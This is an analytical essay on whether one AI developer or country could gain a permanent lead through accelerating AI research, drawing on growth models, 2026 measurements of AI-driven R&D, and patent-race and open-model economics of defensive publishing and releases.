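Ord treats a curve like this, which implies infinite capability, as a description that may fit well for a while and then fails, probably because capability approaches some upper limit. If the limit is the same for everyone, the follower eventually reaches it too. Forethought makes the same point about economies, but suggests a way for a leader to keep its advantage. A country that produced 90% of the world's output might claim the resources of the solar system while it was ahead, and still own them after its rivals had caught up in technology. Those resources are much larger than Earth's, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth.

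The argument for one winner also doesn't depend on growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord gives the example of dA/dt = A × log(A), where growth is faster than exponential but A remains finite at all times. Under this law, a leader that starts 20% ahead is 64% ahead after one unit of time, about 4 times as capable as its competitor after two, and 39 times as capable after three.

He also shows that infinite growth is harder to get than the equation implies, because developers need time to design, train and test each new AI before it can help with the next one. Suppose that a generation takes three months. A rival six months behind is two generations behind, and if every generation doubles capability, the leader is always four times as capable. If a generation takes one month, the same rival is six generations behind and the leader is 64 times as capable. Growth can run to infinity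 only if the generation time falls rapidly toward zero. Once it stops falling, the explosive phase probably ends.

### Adding a leak

The follower in these calculations learns nothing from the leader. Real followers read papers, hire the leader's staff, question its models and sometimes steal its files. A second term in the follower's equation can represent all of this:

dB/dt = B^p + c × (A − B),

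where B is the follower's capability and c is the speed at which the leader's knowledge reaches it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, uses a follower of the same general kind. It starts six months behind, advances by its own research and by picking up the leader's knowledge, and stops receiving that knowledge if it overtakes.

If c = 3 on the three-year scale, the follower closes about a twelfth of the remaining gap every month. At p = 1, the ratio then falls from 1.2 to about 1.02 in two years, whereas without the leak the leader would have kept its 20% advantage forever. Any leak, however slow, eventually brings the ratio to one.

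At p = 2, the difference between the two levels changes at a speed of

(A − B) × (A + B − c).

The leak has a larger effect than the leader's own growth while A + B is below c, and a smaller one after that. The ratio falls to about 1.1 in the first year and is still about 1.1 after two years, when it would have been 2 without the leak. At 29 months it is 1.4 instead of 7. The leader pulls far ahead only in the last days. Three days before the end, the ratio is 4.4, compared with 61 without the leak. A leak of constant speed therefore delays the leader's escape but doesn't prevent it. To prevent it, copying would have to speed up along with the leader's progress. However, the leak fails in the least believable part of the curve, when capability multiplies by ten in less than a month.

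*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds a similar contrast in a network of laboratories. The gaps between closed laboratories that exchange little knowledge grow gradually, as small differences in their internal feedback add up. When knowledge spills over, the laboratories share the feedback. The paper's strategic parameters are illustrative, as c = 3 is here, so neither calculation measures how fast knowledge spills over in practice.

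### What determines the exponent

Ord derives p from a theory of growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the version for AI, the amount of research labor equals computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AI, and

p = 1 + λ − β.

The symbol λ is at most 1, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles progress. The symbol β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. p is above 1 only if λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, p is 1.2 and a lead grows. With β = 0.9, p is 0.8 and the lead shrinks. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation does not guarantee that a gap "could only grow".

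Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so a developer with ten times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips may have them waiting for computing time. If labor and experiments contribute equally to research and the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the labor has only the effect of a 41% increase in both, which halves the effective λ. In the first example, the effective λ falls from 0.7 to 0.35 and p falls from 1.2 to 0.85, which is enough to change the answer from one winner to several.

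Believers in a software explosion reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed supply of chips can run more of them each year. A companion simulation by Forethought accounts for the bottleneck by holding computing power constant throughout. It attributes half of recent AI progress to more computing power and half to better software, and continues only the software half.

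### What the 2026 evidence measures

Leading developers have begun to measure how much of their research AI does. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimated its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Researchers had given the agents these tasks, which would take a person two to four hours each. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the difficult coding for running finished models.

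Neither figure settles the value of p, because both describe how much work AI does, while p describes how much faster progress becomes when AI gets better. Claude could lead 100% of Anthropic's research while p remained below 1, if each discovery made the next one sufficiently harder. The shares don't convert easily into speed, either. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. OpenAI warned in an earlier post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), that because of bottlenecks the overall pace "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics".

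METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a more direct measurement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyze the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central claim.

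Even a reliable doubling in the rate of progress wouldn't be enough to determine p. If p = 2, the percentage growth rate of A doubles each time A doubles, but if p = 1.2, A has to grow 32-fold before the growth rate doubles. An observer would also need to know how much A rose while progress was speeding up, and test scores don't show this because they aren't measured in units of research ability.

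Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra labor produced the doubling. Software is only one source of progress, so software research must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps two to three. Assuming labor and experiments matter equally, she squares that factor to get an increase in labor of about four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten because ideas have also become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. On her numbers, ten times as much labor doubles the pace of overall progress. Returns diminish steeply, but the feedback could still strengthen if the next models multiply labor by far more than ten.

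Tom Davidson of Forethought separates the loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he concludes that the first link is much stronger than he had thought and the third a bit stronger. He changed his mind least about the second, where computing power could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Davidson thinks the evidence favors accelerating progress but that it "could still go either way".

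While people are handing over more of the work to AI each month, progress speeds up whatever the value of p, so acceleration during that period doesn't show whether p is above 1. Once AI does nearly everything and there is no human work left to hand over, progress keeps accelerating if p is above 1, but the growth rate starts to fall if p is below 1. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) similarly warns that gains over a few generations don't imply sustained acceleration, since a large improvement in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next, and the cost of checking new systems may rise.

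### Chips, factories and the time a leader has

People who expect several winners can argue either that p is below 1 or that the leader won't be able to make a temporary advantage permanent.

Scarce computing power slows everyone down, which gives a follower more time. But scarcity could also help the leader if the leader gets most of the computing power. Forethought describes a company that is first to automate its research and then buys the great majority of AI chips, because its demonstrations attract more investment or its algorithms earn more from each chip. The follower's progress would no longer follow the same growth law as the leader's, and the gap between them would widen in months as well as in capability.

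Factories, power stations and armies also take much longer to copy than software. Forethought considers whether one company could outgrow the world if it acquired $1 trillion worth of machines and buildings and had nine months before a rival matched its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. The company would have to double its stock every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Forethought estimates that the stock would double about once a year soon after AGI arrives, and at that speed the company would need almost nine years. Forethought adds in a later note that the scenario is more plausible than this suggests, because the company would have the much better AI produced by a software explosion.

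Slow deployment can also produce a single winner. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in technology, its use and hardware. A country that uses AI more widely learns from using it, improves it, earns more and buys more hardware. This loop can keep widening the gap even if AI never speeds up AI research. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, some early leads faded as technology spread, and others grew into extreme dominance. The simulations assume that AI can fully replace human labor and that developers keep it under control, so they don't give the probability of either outcome.

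### Leaks and countermeasures

Forethought regards leaks as the best objection to its own argument. In the twentieth century, Japan and later China grew faster than the United States partly because they could adopt technologies that others had invented. AI may spread even more easily. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, a single graph showing that the model did better with more computing time helped others to reproduce it. Any developer that sells access to its AI also exposes it to distillation. (An open-weight release goes further, though a trailing developer can publish only what it has.)

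A leader that wanted to stop this could restrict access and keep its best models for internal use. Once AI did the research, fewer employees would know the leader's secrets, so rivals would have fewer people to hire or bribe. But the United States would have to forbid its companies to sell many of their most valuable products abroad, and those companies would lose business to less cautious competitors and to China. Forethought doubts that the country would do this in normal politics. It thinks a small group that had seized power would be more likely to do so, as would an alliance that extended today's export controls on chips to keep AI from authoritarian states.

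Rivals can also pool their resources. In Forethought's model, growth follows a law with p = 2, under which the largest economy grows fastest, but countries that trade freely grow like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so a bloc of all other countries would outgrow it. A leader therefore has to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is possible, because a rise on the scale of Britain's in the industrial revolution would take the United States to about 70%, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

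Such a bloc is unstable, however. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Members who foresee this might prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind. The risk is smaller within a single country, because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider more violent countermeasures. States that feared permanent subjection would have a reason to sabotage the leader's AI program or bomb its data centers. They also argue that very advanced AI might be enough to defeat an opponent with today's AI but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. Military strength depends partly on numbers of drones and other weapons, and a nuclear-armed follower can deter an attack unless the leader finds a way to undermine its deterrent. The objection is that if p is high, the follower won't stay slightly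 behind, because a six-month lag could mean capabilities that differ by a factor of seven or more. But that prospect gives the follower a reason to act early, before the gap grows. In Sytsma's model, too, intervention by the follower works much better while the gap is small, and it does little against an intelligence explosion that is already under way. However, early sabotage may leave every competitor worse off rather than produce several winners.

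### Specialization

No country can currently make advanced chips by itself. The Dutch company ASML, for example, builds the machines that print the finest patterns on them, and a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Even a country with a strong lead in AI would therefore have reasons to keep trading, and its trading partners would keep growing.

Forethought answers that a leader might accept the loss. Suppose that the United States has over half of world output and an end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. The United States still has over half of the total, and if its economy later doubles every year or faster, it soon makes up the loss. It could also threaten to go without trade, which might win it a trade agreement that preserves its lead. This argument works only if growth becomes that fast. At today's rates, where output doubles in about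 30 years, a country would need almost half a century to recover from a two-thirds fall.

Who gains most from trade depends on how many companies can supply the AI. Forethought imagines American AI instructing German workers on how to build robots in existing German factories, so the robots would be in Germany however the profit is divided. If one company controls the best AI, it can charge monopoly prices and take most of the profit, but if several companies compete to sell the same advice, the German factory owners may keep most of it.

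## Theory: when a trailing firm gains by publishing its research

In the patent races described earlier, a firm that falls behind can keep spending or quit. Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or Perish*, described another option, which is to publish what the firm has found. This may leave the leader with a narrower patent or none.

### How a publication blocks a patent

An inventor gets a patent only if the invention is new and would not have been obvious to a skilled person who knew the prior art, which is roughly everything the public already knew. Every publication adds to the prior art, so a firm can make it harder for its rivals to get patents by publishing its research.

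Parchomovsky gives the example of two firms designing a computer chip. The leader's design is 10% faster than the best existing chip, which is enough of an improvement for a patent. The trailing firm's design is 5% faster, which isn't enough. If the trailing firm publishes its design, the leader's chip will be less than 5% faster than the prior art and may no longer qualify.

Publishing is also much easier than patenting. The firm doesn't need a working model or the approval of outside experts, and it can print the article in its own journal. A US court once accepted a doctoral thesis as prior art because a German library had indexed it. The article has to be detailed enough for a skilled person to use, but it doesn't have to describe the leader's whole invention, since a patent examiner can combine it with what was already known. Publishing also keeps the firm free to use its own research,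 which it might otherwise need a license from the leader to do.

Parchomovsky models the race as a dice game. Each firm pays $1 to roll a die that shows 1 or 4, and can pay another $1 to roll again. The numbers stand for research progress. In one version, the stronger firm rolls a 4 two-thirds of the time and the weaker firm half the time. A patent requires an improvement of at least 6 on the prior art, so a firm needs two 4s. The firm that gets the patent earns $20 and its rival earns nothing. But a rival with a total of 5 can publish, which cuts the leader's improvement from 8 to 3. The firms then share the market and earn $8 each.

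| | Nobody may publish | Either firm may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a firm gets a patent | 58% | 25% |
| Research spending by both firms | $3.17 | $3.67 |
| Weaker firm's average gain | $2.39 | $2.50 |
| Stronger firm's average gain | $6.11 | $4.16 |

Parchomovsky concludes that publication turns a winner-take-all race into one with several winners. Research spending rises because a firm that starts badly now has a reason to roll again. However, the weaker firm gains only 11 cents, partly because the stronger firm can also publish when it falls behind. When the two firms are equally good, the option to publish makes both worse off.

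Even the 11-cent gain depends on the assumption that each firm would earn $8 in the shared market. If each earned only $7, the weaker firm's average would be $2.17, and it would be better off if nobody could publish. Parchomovsky acknowledges that the real payoff may be much lower than he assumes, because any firm can use published research.

### The condition for publishing

In *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* (2000), Lichtman, Baker and Kraus worked out when a trailing firm should publish. Their game has two firms and two stages of research. After the first stage, each firm knows whether it succeeded but not whether its rival did. A firm that failed can publish its partial results. Both firms then decide whether to pay for the second stage, which may lead to a patent.

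The patent is worth x if nobody publishes. A publication opens part of the market to everyone and leaves a share α of the patent's value, so the patent is then worth αx. Each firm can expect to earn v in the opened part of the market. Finally, p is the trailing firm's chance of leapfrogging the leader and getting the patent. (It has nothing to do with the earlier exponent p.)

A trailing firm that stays silent can expect p × x. If it publishes, it can expect v + p × αx. Publishing is therefore better if

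v > p × (1 − α) × x.

The left side is what the firm gains in the opened market. The right side is the patent value it destroys, multiplied by the chance that the firm would have won the patent. The cost of the second stage drops out because the firm pays it either way. The possibility that the rival has also failed drops out because such a rival publishes anyway in the equilibrium that Lichtman and colleagues study.

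Suppose the patent is worth 100, publication reduces its value to 40, and the opened market is worth 15 to each firm. A trailing firm with a 20% chance of leapfrogging can expect 15 + 0.2 × 40 = 23 if it publishes and 20 if it doesn't. With a 30% chance, it can expect 27 if it publishes and 30 if it doesn't. The firm gains by publishing only if its chance of leapfrogging is below 25%.

The inequality leaves out the leader's loss because the trailing firm publishes only for its own profit. If the leader has the remaining 80% chance of winning, publication reduces its expected payoff from 80 to 15 + 0.8 × 40 = 47, a loss of 33 compared with the trailing firm's gain of 3.

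Lichtman and colleagues assume that the patent is worth more intact, so 2v can't exceed the value that publication destroys. In the example, v can be at most 30. A firm with more than a 50% chance of leapfrogging therefore never publishes, but such a firm is barely behind.

A firm can also publish and then quit. If the second stage costs 10 in the example, a firm with a 20% chance gets an average of 10 by staying silent and continuing, 13 by publishing and continuing, and 15 by publishing and quitting. Quitting is better than continuing after publication because the patent has become too small to be worth pursuing.

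### Why the opportunity may be rare

Lichtman and colleagues doubt that trailing firms will often want to publish. Any firm can enter the market that publishing opens, where the trailing firm has no patent and has given away its research. If competition reduces v from 15 to 5, the firm should publish only when its chance of leapfrogging is below about 8%. They also expect that a small chance at a big prize will usually be worth more than a modest but certain gain.

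This expectation is a judgment about typical values of v and p, which they did not measure. The inequality also allows the opposite case. A firm with a 2% chance of leapfrogging should publish for any v above 1.2, so a firm that is almost sure to lose can benefit from publishing even if it gains very little from the opened market.

In 2000, however, American law gave such a firm few ways to block the leader. The patent went to the first firm to invent, not the first to apply. If the leader already had the complete idea when a rival published, it had a year from the publication to file, and it could use the published research to finish the work. A firm that was certain to lose was therefore usually too late to block the patent by publishing, and a firm that could still block it often had some chance of winning it.

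This part of the objection is weaker today because the America Invents Act of 2011 gave priority to the first inventor to file. Parchomovsky had pointed out that such a rule lengthens the period in which a publication can block a patent, and *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (2024) finds that after the Act, firms published more in fields where they lagged.

Publishing can also backfire in court by helping the leader show that its invention was not obvious. Judges treat other firms' failures as evidence of this, and an article full of incomplete results may show that a competent rival tried and failed. If the trailing firm then waits and copies the leader's invention, judges may count the copying as further evidence. Its safest course is to stop pursuing the invention, which means giving up any remaining chance of the patent.

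### Paying a rival not to publish

In the example with a 20% chance of leapfrogging, publication lowers the two firms' combined expected payoff from 100 to 70. Both would do better if the leader paid the trailing firm not to publish. The payment would have to be between 3, the trailing firm's expected gain from publishing, and 33, the leader's expected loss. The leader could pay by offering a cheap license to its patent.

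In Parchomovsky's dice game, the leading firm would pay the trailing firm $10 not to publish. That is the $8 the trailing firm would get by publishing, plus half of the $4 by which the $20 patent exceeds two $8 shares of the open market. The weaker firm's average gain rises to $3.17 if the firms can bargain this way, compared with $2.50 if it can publish but not bargain.

The public would do worse, because it would wait longer for the research and pay monopoly prices for the product. Lichtman and colleagues expect that two firms in such an agreement would also slow down.

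The trailing firm has to convince the leader that it would publish. A firm with a 30% chance of leapfrogging would lower its expected payoff by 3 by publishing, and a leader who knew this should refuse to pay. But the leader usually doesn't know this, and if it refuses and the firm publishes, the leader's expected payoff falls from 70 to 43.

Parchomovsky thinks this uncertainty will usually prevent a bargain. A leader that pays one firm may receive threats from many others and may have no practical way to tell the real ones from the bluffs. He therefore expects leaders to refuse all such bargains, even though a rival may then publish. He also cites a problem Kenneth Arrow described in 1962: an inventor with an unprotected idea can't prove its value to a buyer without revealing it.

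Lichtman and colleagues reply that Arrow's problem doesn't arise, because a firm that was going to publish its article anyway loses nothing by showing it to the leader first. If the leader pays, the firm can leave the article unpublished. They are right, but a finished article proves only that the firm has something to publish. The leader still can't tell whether publishing would be in the firm's interest.

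Lichtman and colleagues list other obstacles to a deal in which the leader pays a trailing firm not to publish. If several firms would benefit from the silence, each may wait for another to pay. The two sides may disagree about what the patent is worth or how to split the savings, and the leader can drag out the talks until it has filed its application. A deal also makes the race more profitable for the firms in it, so it may attract newcomers who overtake the leader or demand payments of their own. An agreement between rivals that protects one firm's monopoly may also violate antitrust law. Like Parchomovsky, Lichtman and colleagues think such deals are unlikely, but they are less willing to rule them out.

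### Publishing to gain time

A trailing firm may publish even if the opened market is worth nothing to it. *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2005) studies firms that publish although they still want the patent. Publishing raises the standard for a patent, so every firm has to do more research to get one and the race lasts longer. An earlier version, *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race* (Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti, 2000), says that a longer race may give the trailing firm a better chance to catch up.

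*Defensive Publications in an R&D Race* (Bar, 2006) finds that a follower publishes when the leader is close to winning. A calculation shows why it might wait until then. Suppose a patent requires ten steps beyond the prior art, and the two firms are always equally likely to take the next step. If the leader has taken nine steps and the follower five, the follower can win only by taking the next five in a row, which has a probability of about 3%.

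Suppose the follower now publishes its five steps, all of which the leader already knew. This moves the prior art forward by five steps, so the leader needs six more steps and the follower needs ten. The follower is still four steps behind, but its chance of winning has risen to 15% because the longer race gives it more chances to overtake the leader by luck.

Publishing would have helped the follower much less earlier in the race. When the leader had taken five steps and the follower one, publishing that step would have raised the follower's chance of winning from 13% to only 15%.

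The delay costs money, since both firms have to do more research and the winner gets the patent later. This fits Bar's finding that firms are more likely to publish if they are patient or if their research is more likely to succeed. When a firm can choose both how much to publish and how much to invest in research, it substitutes publishing for investment, so it delays the leader when it might otherwise have tried to speed up its own research.

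Bar also finds that a firm may publish to protect the profits it earns from a patent it already holds. The incumbent in the earlier example, which earned 60 from its current product, would benefit from every month that no rival patented a better one.

In these models, one firm still gets the full patent, so the race remains winner-take-all. The follower gains a better chance of winning it. In Lichtman and colleagues' model, by contrast, publication creates a second prize, the opened market, which a firm can benefit from without winning the race.

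### Why a leader might publish

Lichtman and colleagues find, to their own surprise, that the leader may have a better reason to publish than the trailing firm, which is to drive its rival out of the race. Suppose two firms must each spend 35 to continue a race for a patent worth 100. The leader has a 60% chance of winning and the trailing firm 40%, so their expected gains, after that spending, are 25 and 5.

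The leader then publishes some of its research. The patent's value falls to 70, and the trailing firm's chance of winning rises to 45% because it has learned something. But 45% of 70 is 31.5, less than the 35 it would have to spend, so it quits. The leader has given up 30% of the patent's value but no longer faces a 40% risk of losing the patent, so it gains 70 − 35 = 35 instead of 25.

This strategy fails if the trailing firm stays in the race after the publication, as it would if continuing cost only 30. The leader's average gain would then fall from 30 to 8.5, because it would have a smaller patent to win and a stronger rival to beat.

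The leader can also publish to correct a rival's overconfidence. In another of their examples, the trailing firm has a 20% chance of winning but believes it has 60%, and each firm again has to spend 35 to continue. The leader's publication reduces the patent's value from 100 to 85 and raises the trailing firm's real chance to 30%, but it also lets the trailing firm know that chance. The trailing firm quits because 30% of 85 is only 25.5, less than the 35 it would have to spend, and the leader's average gain rises from 45 to 50. In the patent races of Fudenberg and colleagues, a delay in seeing the leader's progress gave a follower a reason to stay, and here the leader removes that delay by publishing.

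If the leader only wants to show how far ahead it is, it can give its rival a private demonstration and keep the patent intact. A private deal is harder if the leader needs to shrink the prize. Before anyone knows what the invention will look like, the firms would have to agree on what the trailing firm must not research, and the leader would have to check that it complied.

Parchomovsky suggests a defensive reason for the leader to publish. Under American law, an inventor could publish first and still apply for a patent within a year, so the leader might use its own article to protect itself against a rival's. Lichtman and colleagues reject this argument because the rival can still publish, and the leader's article only starts a one-year deadline for its own patent application.

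Whatever the patent rules, a rival can use published research and learn from it where it stands. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) examines these effects without relying on patents. A leader's disclosure signals its commitment to the project, which may persuade the follower to quit, but it also helps a follower with weaker results. When competition between the finished products is weak and development costs are moderate, the leader abandons the project if its early results are poor and discloses them if they are fairly good. It often keeps very good results secret because they would help the follower too much. If development costs are low, disclosure won't make the follower quit, so the leader discloses nothing.

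Ponce (2007), in *Knowledge Disclosure as Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, considers an inventor who publishes to stop a rival from patenting a related invention. The publication lowers the rival's chance of patenting any given invention, which discourages research, but it also makes the research cheaper. If the lower cost has the larger effect, the rival does more research than it would have without the publication and is more likely to invent something.

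News of progress can have the same mixed effect even if it gives rivals no technical help. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that can warn the public about a dangerous capability, but a rival may infer from the warning that the laboratory has advanced. Ding notes that such news discourages a rival if it can't catch up and gives it a reason to speed up if it can. He mentions that OpenAI began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. In his model, the rival speeds up only some of the time, because laboratories are most likely to keep quiet when their lead is valuable and a rival could still overcome it.

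## Theory: when a trailing AI developer gains by releasing its model

In the patent models, publishing hurts the leader because of a legal rule about prior art. A trailing AI developer that releases its model gets no help from that rule, because frontier AI developers don't need a patent to sell their models. The developer may still gain if outsiders improve the model, if the free model lowers the price of better ones, or if it sells something people buy along with the model.

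### Help from outsiders

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model a race in which each developer decides whether to open its model. Every developer has a position, which measures its scientific progress. A developer that opens its model moves forward by H, because outsiders fix and extend the model and because a better reputation makes it easier to recruit. Its rivals can study the model, so they move forward too. The developer's payoff is

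own position − position of its best rival.

A developer gains by releasing its model if H is greater than G, the amount by which the release raises the best rival's position.

Suppose the leader is at 100, the runner-up at 90 and a third developer at 60. If the third developer opens its model, it gains 5 from outside help, the leader learns enough to gain 2, and the runner-up gains 8. The third developer was 40 behind the best rival and is now 37 behind, so it should open. The runner-up's gain doesn't affect this gap, because the runner-up is still behind the leader. If the leader instead opened its own, better model, it would also gain 5, but the runner-up would gain 12 and reach 102. The leader's margin would shrink from 10 to 3, so it keeps its model closed.

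Trailing developers are therefore more likely to open their models, because a leader has little to learn from a weaker model. This assumes that H doesn't also shrink. Programmers have more reason to improve the best free model than the third-best, so a developer that is far behind may get little help. A weaker model can also contain an idea that the leader lacks. Nobody has measured H or G for a real release. Mladenovic and colleagues also warn that the exact condition is very sensitive to errors, because a release can change which rival is best.

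That possibility also gives developers a reason to release only part of their work. Suppose the leader is at 100 and the runner-up at 95, and a full release by a third developer would add 5 to its own position, 2 to the leader's and 12 to the runner-up's. The runner-up would reach 107, so the best rival's position would rise by 7. That is more than the third developer's gain of 5, so it should not release everything. If it releases half, perhaps the weights without the data and code, it gains 2.5 while the leader and the runner-up both reach 101. The rise in the best rival's position, G, is then only 1, so the release is worthwhile.

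In this model, a release moves the developer and its rivals forward without destroying a prize or taking anything from the leader. The model therefore explains why a trailing developer might open its work even if it has no wish to deny the leader anything. Mladenovic and colleagues describe the setting as winner-takes-all, but a developer that goes from 40 behind to 37 behind gains 3 in this model. In a winner-take-all race, it would gain nothing unless the smaller gap improved its chance of finishing first.

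### What a free model does to the price of a better one

A trailing developer's release can reduce the leader's revenue once customers can choose between the two models. Suppose the leader sells a closed model worth $10 a day to every customer. If the best free model is worth $4 a day to each of them, they will pay up to $6 for the closed one. If a trailing developer then releases a free model worth $8 a day, they will pay only up to $2. The leader's revenue falls by two-thirds, even though its model is still the best available.

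The quality of the free model determines whether the leader now has less reason to improve its own. The table shows what the leader could charge before and after an upgrade that makes its model worth $13.

| Value of the best free model | Price of the leader's current model | Price after the upgrade | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | $9 | $3 |
| $8 | $2 | $5 | $3 |
| $12 | $0 | $1 | $1 |

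As long as the free model is worse than the leader's current one, it lowers both prices equally, so the upgrade is still worth $3. A company that has no model yet, however, would earn $6 per customer by building the $10 model in the first row and $2 in the second, so free models discourage newcomers from training closed models.

The leader has less reason to upgrade its model if it expects a free model to overtake its current one. Suppose the leader would sell the upgraded model for 100 days, and the best free model is worth $4 for the first 50 days and $12 after that. The upgrade then brings in an extra $3 a day for the first 50 days and $1 a day for the other 50, for a total of $200 per customer. Without the better free model, it would have brought in $300. If the upgrade costs $250 per customer, the leader should cancel it. A trailing developer might therefore reduce the leader's investment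 just by announcing a future release, if the leader believes the announcement.

A closed rival can also push prices down. If the trailing developer sold its $8 model for barely more than the cost of running it, the leader could still charge a premium of only about $2. A release makes a difference if the trailing developer would otherwise have charged more, if it could not have served everyone, or if customers didn't trust it as a supplier. Once the weights are public, any company with enough computers can offer the model, and the developer can't raise the price later.

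### When pressure makes leaders invest more

In this price model, a free competitor never makes the leader try harder, partly because no competitor is level with the leader. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) studies industries in which two firms are either level or one step apart. Tougher competition can reduce level firms' current profit by more than it reduces the profit from being ahead, so they do more research to get ahead.

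To apply this to AI, suppose two companies sell equally good closed models worth $10. They avoid a price war, and each charges $3 and serves half the customers, so each earns an average of $1.50 per customer in the whole market. If one upgrades to a $13 model, its rival will cut its price toward zero, and the upgraded company can charge everyone $3, a gain of $1.50 per customer. Now suppose a third developer releases a free model worth $10. Nobody will pay for the two old models, but an upgraded one would still sell for $3, so the gain from upgrading doubles to $3 per customer.

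When firms with equal technology stop cooperating on prices, a company one step behind has less reason to invest. It now earns nothing until it overtakes the leader, whereas before it could earn a share of the market by catching up. According to the formulas of Aghion and colleagues, if firms cannot copy each other, moving from the greatest possible cooperation on prices to none raises level firms' research by 41% and lowers a follower's by 20%.

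They tested the theory on 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994, measuring innovation by patents and competition by profit margins. Innovation rose and then fell as competition increased, peaking near the median level of competition, where profit after the cost of capital was about 5% of sales. Because innovation can itself change how competitive an industry is, they also used privatizations and other policy changes to isolate the effect of competition, and found a similar curve. The rise was steeper in industries where firms had similar levels of technology. These companies faced ordinary competitors who charged for their products, so the data can't show how strongly a free product would affect a few AI companies.

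Some evidence suggests that frontier developers respond to each other quickly. In the sample used by *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), 8 of 30 frontier releases came from Anthropic, and the median Anthropic release followed a rival's frontier release by a week. Training a frontier model takes longer than that, so this is evidence of how companies time their releases, but we can infer little from it about how much they invest in their next models.

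The effect of releasing a model for free depends on whether the trailing developer faces one leader or several companies tied for the lead. A free model can take revenue from a single leader without giving it more reason to invest. If several companies are tied, the free model can still take revenue from them, but it can also push them further ahead.

### Earning money from a complement

A developer that gives its model away still has to pay its researchers. *Strategy Letter V* (Spolsky, 2002) explains why software companies often fund free products. Demand for a product rises when its complements get cheaper, as cheaper flights to Miami raise demand for hotel rooms there. A company therefore gains if many suppliers compete to provide its product's complement at the lowest possible price. Microsoft, for example, kept the right to license its operating system to every maker of personal computers.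 The makers competed on price, people bought more computers, and Microsoft sold an operating system for nearly all of them.

The same calculation can favor releasing an AI model. Suppose a company that rents out computing power earns $20 million a year from its own trailing model. It should give the model away if doing so would add more than $20 million a year to its profit from renting computers. A leader that earns $5 billion a year from its model would need more than $5 billion in extra profit from its other businesses, so the complement motive is stronger for trailing developers. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) draws a related contrast between OpenAI, whose business goal is to have the best model, and Meta, which can treat AI as a tool for its other businesses.

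A company can also give something away both to help its own products and to weaken a rival. *Laws of Tech*, the essayist Gwern's long list of such cases, quotes an account of how the computer maker DEC paid for the X Window System in the 1980s. X was free software for displaying windows on a screen. DEC feared that its competitor Sun would establish its own graphics system as the standard and control the market. DEC's stated aim was to "reset the competition". Once X was available to everyone, companies had to compete on hardware, where DEC was strong.

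The complement has to be something that competitors can't supply just as well. Gwern's warning example is Stability AI, which funded the development of image-generating models and released them. It hoped to earn money by hosting and customizing them, but other companies offered cheaper hosting or better specialized services. Spolsky thought Sun was making the same mistake in 2002. It was giving away software to sell more hardware, but its Java language made it easier for customers to switch to another company's hardware.

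### Customers who are used to a model

Customers don't all move to a free model as soon as it is good enough, because they may have to rewrite their instructions, repeat their tests and retrain their staff. In the price model, if switching costs a customer the equivalent of $3 a day, the leader can charge $5 instead of $2 when competing with the free model worth $8. The leader therefore keeps part of the prize after the release.

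*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how such experience affects how open an established developer chooses to be. The developer sets a license fee and decides how much technical information and tooling to publish. A second company pays the fee and adapts the model for its users. Later, a rival developer offers a competing model. The second company's experience with the first model makes that model cheaper to keep using, but the published material makes both models easier to adapt.

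If experience matters little, the established developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave later. If experience matters more, it keeps the high fee but publishes less, so that switching stays difficult. If experience matters a great deal, it lowers the fee to get the customer to use the model heavily, which lets it publish more again. An observer therefore can't tell just from a company becoming more open whether it is giving up its customers or making it harder for them to leave.

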